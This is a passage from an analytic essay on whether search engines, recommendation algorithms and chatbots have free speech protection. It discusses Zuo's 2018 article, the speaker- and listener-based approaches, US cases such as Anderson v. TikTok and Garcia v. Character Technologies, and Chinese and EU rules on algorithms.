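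Eight weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit addressed the other half of Zuo's complaint, that platforms lacked a speaker's duties. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", a dangerous dare, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died attempting it. Her mother sued, and a trial court dismissed the case under Section 230. The appeal court revived it. The judges reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech under the First Amendment, they are also its own speech under Section 230, and clause (c)(1) protects only information that someone else provides. A company that claimed First Amendment protection for its recommendations could not then use that clause to avoid liability for them.

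This is close to what Zuo wanted, but it is one appeal court's view. The judges acknowledged that other circuits had ruled differently and that their decision might conflict with their own earlier ruling in *Green v. AOL*, on which the *Langdon* court had relied. Goldman criticized the decision in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. Tom McBrien (2024), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, approved of the result but not the court's reasoning. The ruling only allowed the suit to continue, and TikTok could presumably still argue that the First Amendment itself protects its recommendations.

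Neither court decided whether search results are speech. The Third Circuit said that if Nylah had found the video by searching, TikTok might look more like a store of other people's material. The U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own content standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) interprets the decision as protecting little beyond the enforcement of a platform's own content standards. On that reading, Zhang San's air-quality program is protected because it applies Zhang San's idea of a good article, but the general search engine may not be. Zuo could not find a dividing line between the two, but this reading suggests there may be one.

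The subject requirement has also lasted longer than Zuo expected. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the law protects people who write an algorithm to apply their own editorial choices, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify, because it is unclear whether a person has made that choice. Barrett added that foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so foreign control of a platform's decisions might matter too. Furman had dismissed the Chinese government's alleged role at Baidu as irrelevant.

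## Speakers, listeners and the speech of AI

Zuo doubts that "speaker" and "speech" have an essence, or that finding one would show a court how to treat a search engine. In the last part of the 2018 article, Zuo calls the search for definitions the essentialist approach and proposes asking instead whom free speech should serve. Zuo describes this alternative as pragmatic in Judge Posner's sense, which means comparing the likely consequences of each choice and weighing the benefits against the drawbacks.

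The speaker-based approach holds that free speech exists mainly to protect the person who speaks, while the listener-based approach holds that it exists mainly to give the public valuable information, whatever its source. Zuo takes this distinction from Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, American law professors who examined the free speech rights of AI in *Siri-ously?* (2015), and also cites the sequel they wrote with Margot Kaminski. Massaro and Norton found surprisingly few obstacles in American law to protecting a machine's speech, partly because so much of that law already rests on the interests of listeners. Zuo's contribution is mainly to connect their argument to Fiss's street-corner speaker and bring it to Chinese readers.

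### The listener in broadcasting law

The passers-by play little part in Fiss's picture of the street corner. Zuo argues that mass media made this picture unrealistic, because most citizens in the age of radio and television never address a crowd but spend a lot of time as an audience. Zuo cites the 2012 article on mass media, *"基于媒介"模式* ("The 'Medium-Based' Model"), for this point.

The leading case is *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, ordered it to give Cook time to reply. The station said the order violated its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court sided with the commission, saying that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters because there were far fewer frequencies than people who wanted them.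 But five years later, in *Tornillo*, the Court struck down a very similar right of reply against newspapers.

Zuo calls *Red Lion* the earliest statement of the listener-based approach, but an older case supports the argument better. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office held communist publications from abroad, including an issue of the *Peking Review*, until the addressee asked for them in writing. The Court struck the rule down because it burdened the addressee's rights, without needing to decide whether a publisher in Beijing had any. Defenders of AI speech can cite the case as precedent that the listener's right is enough even if the source has none.

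Listeners' interests also led to opposite results in the two cases, preventing government interference in *Lamont* and justifying it in *Red Lion*. Zuo quotes *Red Lion* while arguing that the listener-based approach favours protecting algorithms, but does not mention that the regulator won. A search company could make a listener-based argument that the state should keep out because listeners need its results, but a regulator could also make one for stepping in because listeners need better results.

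American courts have mostly followed the companies' version since *Bellotti*, which protected a bank's political spending. Morgan Weiland criticises this development in *Expanding the Periphery and Threatening the Core*. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Weiland argues that the Supreme Court has separated the individual's right to speak from the reasons for protecting it, so that any interference with any flow of information now looks suspect. The *Moody* majority also used the language of listeners when, as *First Amendment Governance* notes, it called citizens' access to information from many sources "the whole project of the First Amendment". It still sided with the platforms over their feeds. Balkin expects companies, not their users, to be the main winners when their free speech interests conflict.

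Zuo also relies on Alexander Meiklejohn, an American philosopher and a leading defender of the self-government theory. Meiklejohn wrote that what matters is that "everything worth saying shall be said", not that everyone speaks. Zuo infers that words with no value to listeners do not deserve protection, even if they are plainly speech.

Meiklejohn would probably have objected. The remark describes a town meeting, where the chair may stop someone who wanders off the subject or repeats what others have said, but may not silence a view because of the side it takes. Nie Lu, in *作為自治的言論自由* ("Free Speech as Self-Government"), a review of the Chinese translation, stresses that Meiklejohn considered this freedom absolute and rejected even Holmes's rule allowing punishment of speech that creates a "clear and present danger". Meiklejohn's rule for running a meeting is far from letting the state decide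 which opinions are valuable.

### A parrot, a search engine and strong AI

Under the speaker-based approach, a talking parrot on Fiss's soapbox would get no protection, however well it talked, because it isn't a person. A human speaker gets the benefit of the doubt even when the message is obscure, and Zuo extends this even to a baker's cakes. Under the listener-based approach, a parrot that merely repeated sounds would also get no protection. But if it somehow said something of value to people, Zuo argues, the law could protect what it said, just as it could protect an extraterrestrial's words.

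A search engine, like the parrot, is not a person, but a person wrote it. Under the speaker-based approach, it can therefore be protected only if it helps that person speak. Zuo thinks a strict supporter of the approach would find this link too indirect. A program that selects and presents material may also compete with human speakers for an audience, in which case protecting it could harm the people the approach is meant to serve. The listener-based approach protects search results because people use them to find things out, regardless of any link to the programmer.

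Zuo then turned to strong AI, the 2018 article's term for a system that can do all the work humans can. A machine with a human face and voice would seem to be speaking more than a list of links does. Yet it would also act with less human direction than a search engine, so less of what it said would come from a person. Zuo thought strong AI would have little trouble meeting the object requirement, since assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's Xiaoice already produced something closer to ordinary speech than political donations are. But the subject requirement would again raise the question of what a person is.

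If free speech serves human speakers, strong AI has no claim to it, and its fluency counts against it because it can replace those speakers. If free speech serves listeners, anything strong AI says that is useful to people deserves protection. Zuo, following Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, extends this protection to conversations between machines, provided that humans can learn something from them.

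This does not escape definitions as fully as Zuo hopes. The speaker-based approach still requires a human speaker, so it keeps the subject requirement and only adds a reason for it. The listener-based approach does change the question, but it needs an account of value, and "valuable" is no easier to define than "speech". Zuo also assumes that listeners are better off the more valuable speech they get, which fits badly with the article's own point that attention has become scarce. If people can take in only a limited amount, large quantities of decent machine-written text may keep them from finding something better. Hsu Ping-hua, in the Taiwanese article *新興溝通科技與言論自由* ("Emerging Communication Technologies and Freedom of Speech"), argues that leaving AI speech unprotected would let the state suppress it and deprive people of information, but also that its speed and scale can overload and manipulate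 them.

Zuo does not choose between the approaches. Zuo says only that new technology sometimes forces lawyers to weigh real interests and decide, and denies any wish to belittle the conceptual debate. The article does not do this weighing, and it includes no estimate of what listeners would lose if the law left algorithms unprotected or of what harm protected algorithms might do. One sentence mentions the fear that AI might replace humanity, along with Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and OpenAI, mainly to explain what strong AI means. It would be wrong to cite the article as an argument for AI rights or as a warning about AI.

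Zuo's work on China suggests a reason to doubt the listener-based approach. If machines supplied the public with plenty of songs, people would have little to complain about as listeners. But the right to cultural construction, as Zuo restated it in 2024, is about ordinary people taking part in making culture, so listening alone would not satisfy it. A chatbot could help an amateur finish a love song, or it could fill a website with so many songs that nobody hears the amateur's. Zuo has not connected the two lines of work, and appears to have published nothing on generative AI since ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

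### Who decides what is valuable

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to stop taking an antidepressant, and both receive the same accurate description of how doctors reduce the dose. One uses it to have a better conversation with a doctor, while the other follows it alone and becomes seriously ill. Under the listener-based approach, the answer deserves protection if it has value for its human audience, but here it has value for one listener and harms the other.

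American courts avoid this problem with books by refusing to judge reader by reader. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeal court held that the publisher was not liable, partly because such suits could discourage people from sharing ideas. The same reasoning would protect the chatbot's answer. But a publisher doesn't know who is reading its book, whereas the second user may have spent an hour telling the chatbot about previous relapses. That makes the exchange more like a consultation, and a doctor who gives a patient careless advice cannot usually escape liability by invoking free speech. In the 2016 article on advertising law, Zuo similarly distinguished professional speech from public debate.

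Somebody must still decide what is valuable. Officials could do it, but Fiss's street-corner speaker needed protection from that kind of judgment. Users know what they want but not always whether an answer is right, which is often why they asked. AI companies already make such decisions when they train a chatbot to refuse some requests, but they also profit from keeping people talking. The disciplines in Post's theory are a more promising basis for judging medical or scientific answers, though they offer little help in judging the value of a conversation with an imaginary friend. Joseph Blocher's *Listening on Campus* (2025) considers academic freedom from the audience's side. A reply to it, *Remarks on Academic Freedom and Free Speech*, argues that only academic judgment can resolve disputes over campus speech but concedes, as Blocher does, that public trust in that judgment has badly weakened.

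The first important ruling involved that last kind of conversation. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked a federal trial court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. They relied heavily on users' right to receive speech, an almost purely listener-based argument.

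In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the question.

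The ruling is preliminary and comes from a single trial judge, but it counts against two of Zuo's expectations. Zuo thought a talking machine would easily meet the object requirement, and that a focus on listeners would let lawyers stop asking what speech is. Conway accepted the focus on listeners but still asked that question.

Scholars have since defended both answers. Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because nobody communicates when a system like ChatGPT produces them. He worries that First Amendment protection could endanger laws against AI-assisted bioterrorism or cyberattacks, which will have to limit what the systems may produce. Bassini, in *Speech without a Speaker*, instead considers protecting generative AI's output through people's right to receive information, which does not require a human speaker. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules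 for AI Algorithms* reports Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam's broader claim that the First Amendment covers algorithms that craft content, including those that curate and recommend it.

Readers lose something when a government forbids a chatbot to discuss a massacre or a corrupt minister, even if, as Salib rightly says, the system's developer usually has no particular message in mind. *Lamont* gives those readers a basis for objecting. The listener-based approach works best against such bans and poorly as a test of individual answers, because a court would have to assess each answer for each user. A court could instead presume that chatbots' answers have value to the public, which would stop the state from suppressing ideas and still let someone like Garcia sue over a dangerous design. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski likewise thought that concern for listeners could justify regulating AI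 speech as well as protecting it.

### Whether other countries need the same hurdle

At the end of the 2018 article, Zuo writes that anyone who wants to regulate an algorithm in the United States must first overcome free speech objections, and that this is already settled there. Zuo asks whether other countries need to accept the same starting point, or whether doing so would just let American companies set the agenda.

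Free speech law has turned out to be a weaker obstacle to regulation in the United States than Zuo thought. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for children, who need a parent's verified consent to use them and by default get no more than an hour a day. In August 2026 a federal trial court in San Jose refused to block the law while technology companies challenged it, so their free speech argument no longer succeeds every time. Masnick (2026), in *editorial discretion*, attacked the decision for protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it.

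China regulated recommendation algorithms without first having to settle whether a recommendation was the company's speech. Its rules, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and forbid designs that encourage addiction. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. The Chinese debate had often skipped the speech question too. In *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of Algorithmic Transparency"), Shen Weiwei uses Zuo's contrast between essentialism and pragmatism to ask how the state should regulate algorithms, not whether it may. Shen finds compulsory transparency often unworkable and prefers to hold companies accountable after something goes wrong.

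The same Chinese rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values". A company could comply by burying a song about a corrupt mayor, and the songwriter would have no practical way to object. More generally, Kong Xiangwen explains in *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* ("Public Law Reflections on the Regulation of Platform Content") that the state gives platforms vague duties to police content, so they have reason to remove too much. Because a private company does the removing, the limits that public law places on officials do not apply. Kong wants clearer duties and an obligation on platforms to protect users' basic rights.

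Zuo's question is about companies' claim to free speech. A country can decline to treat a company's ranking as the company's speech without rejecting users' claim to free speech, but it still needs some way to protect the people whose words are ranked and those who want to read them. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly lets users of the largest platforms opt out of profiling, but it does not order platforms to promote official values. It also lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove or demote their posts.
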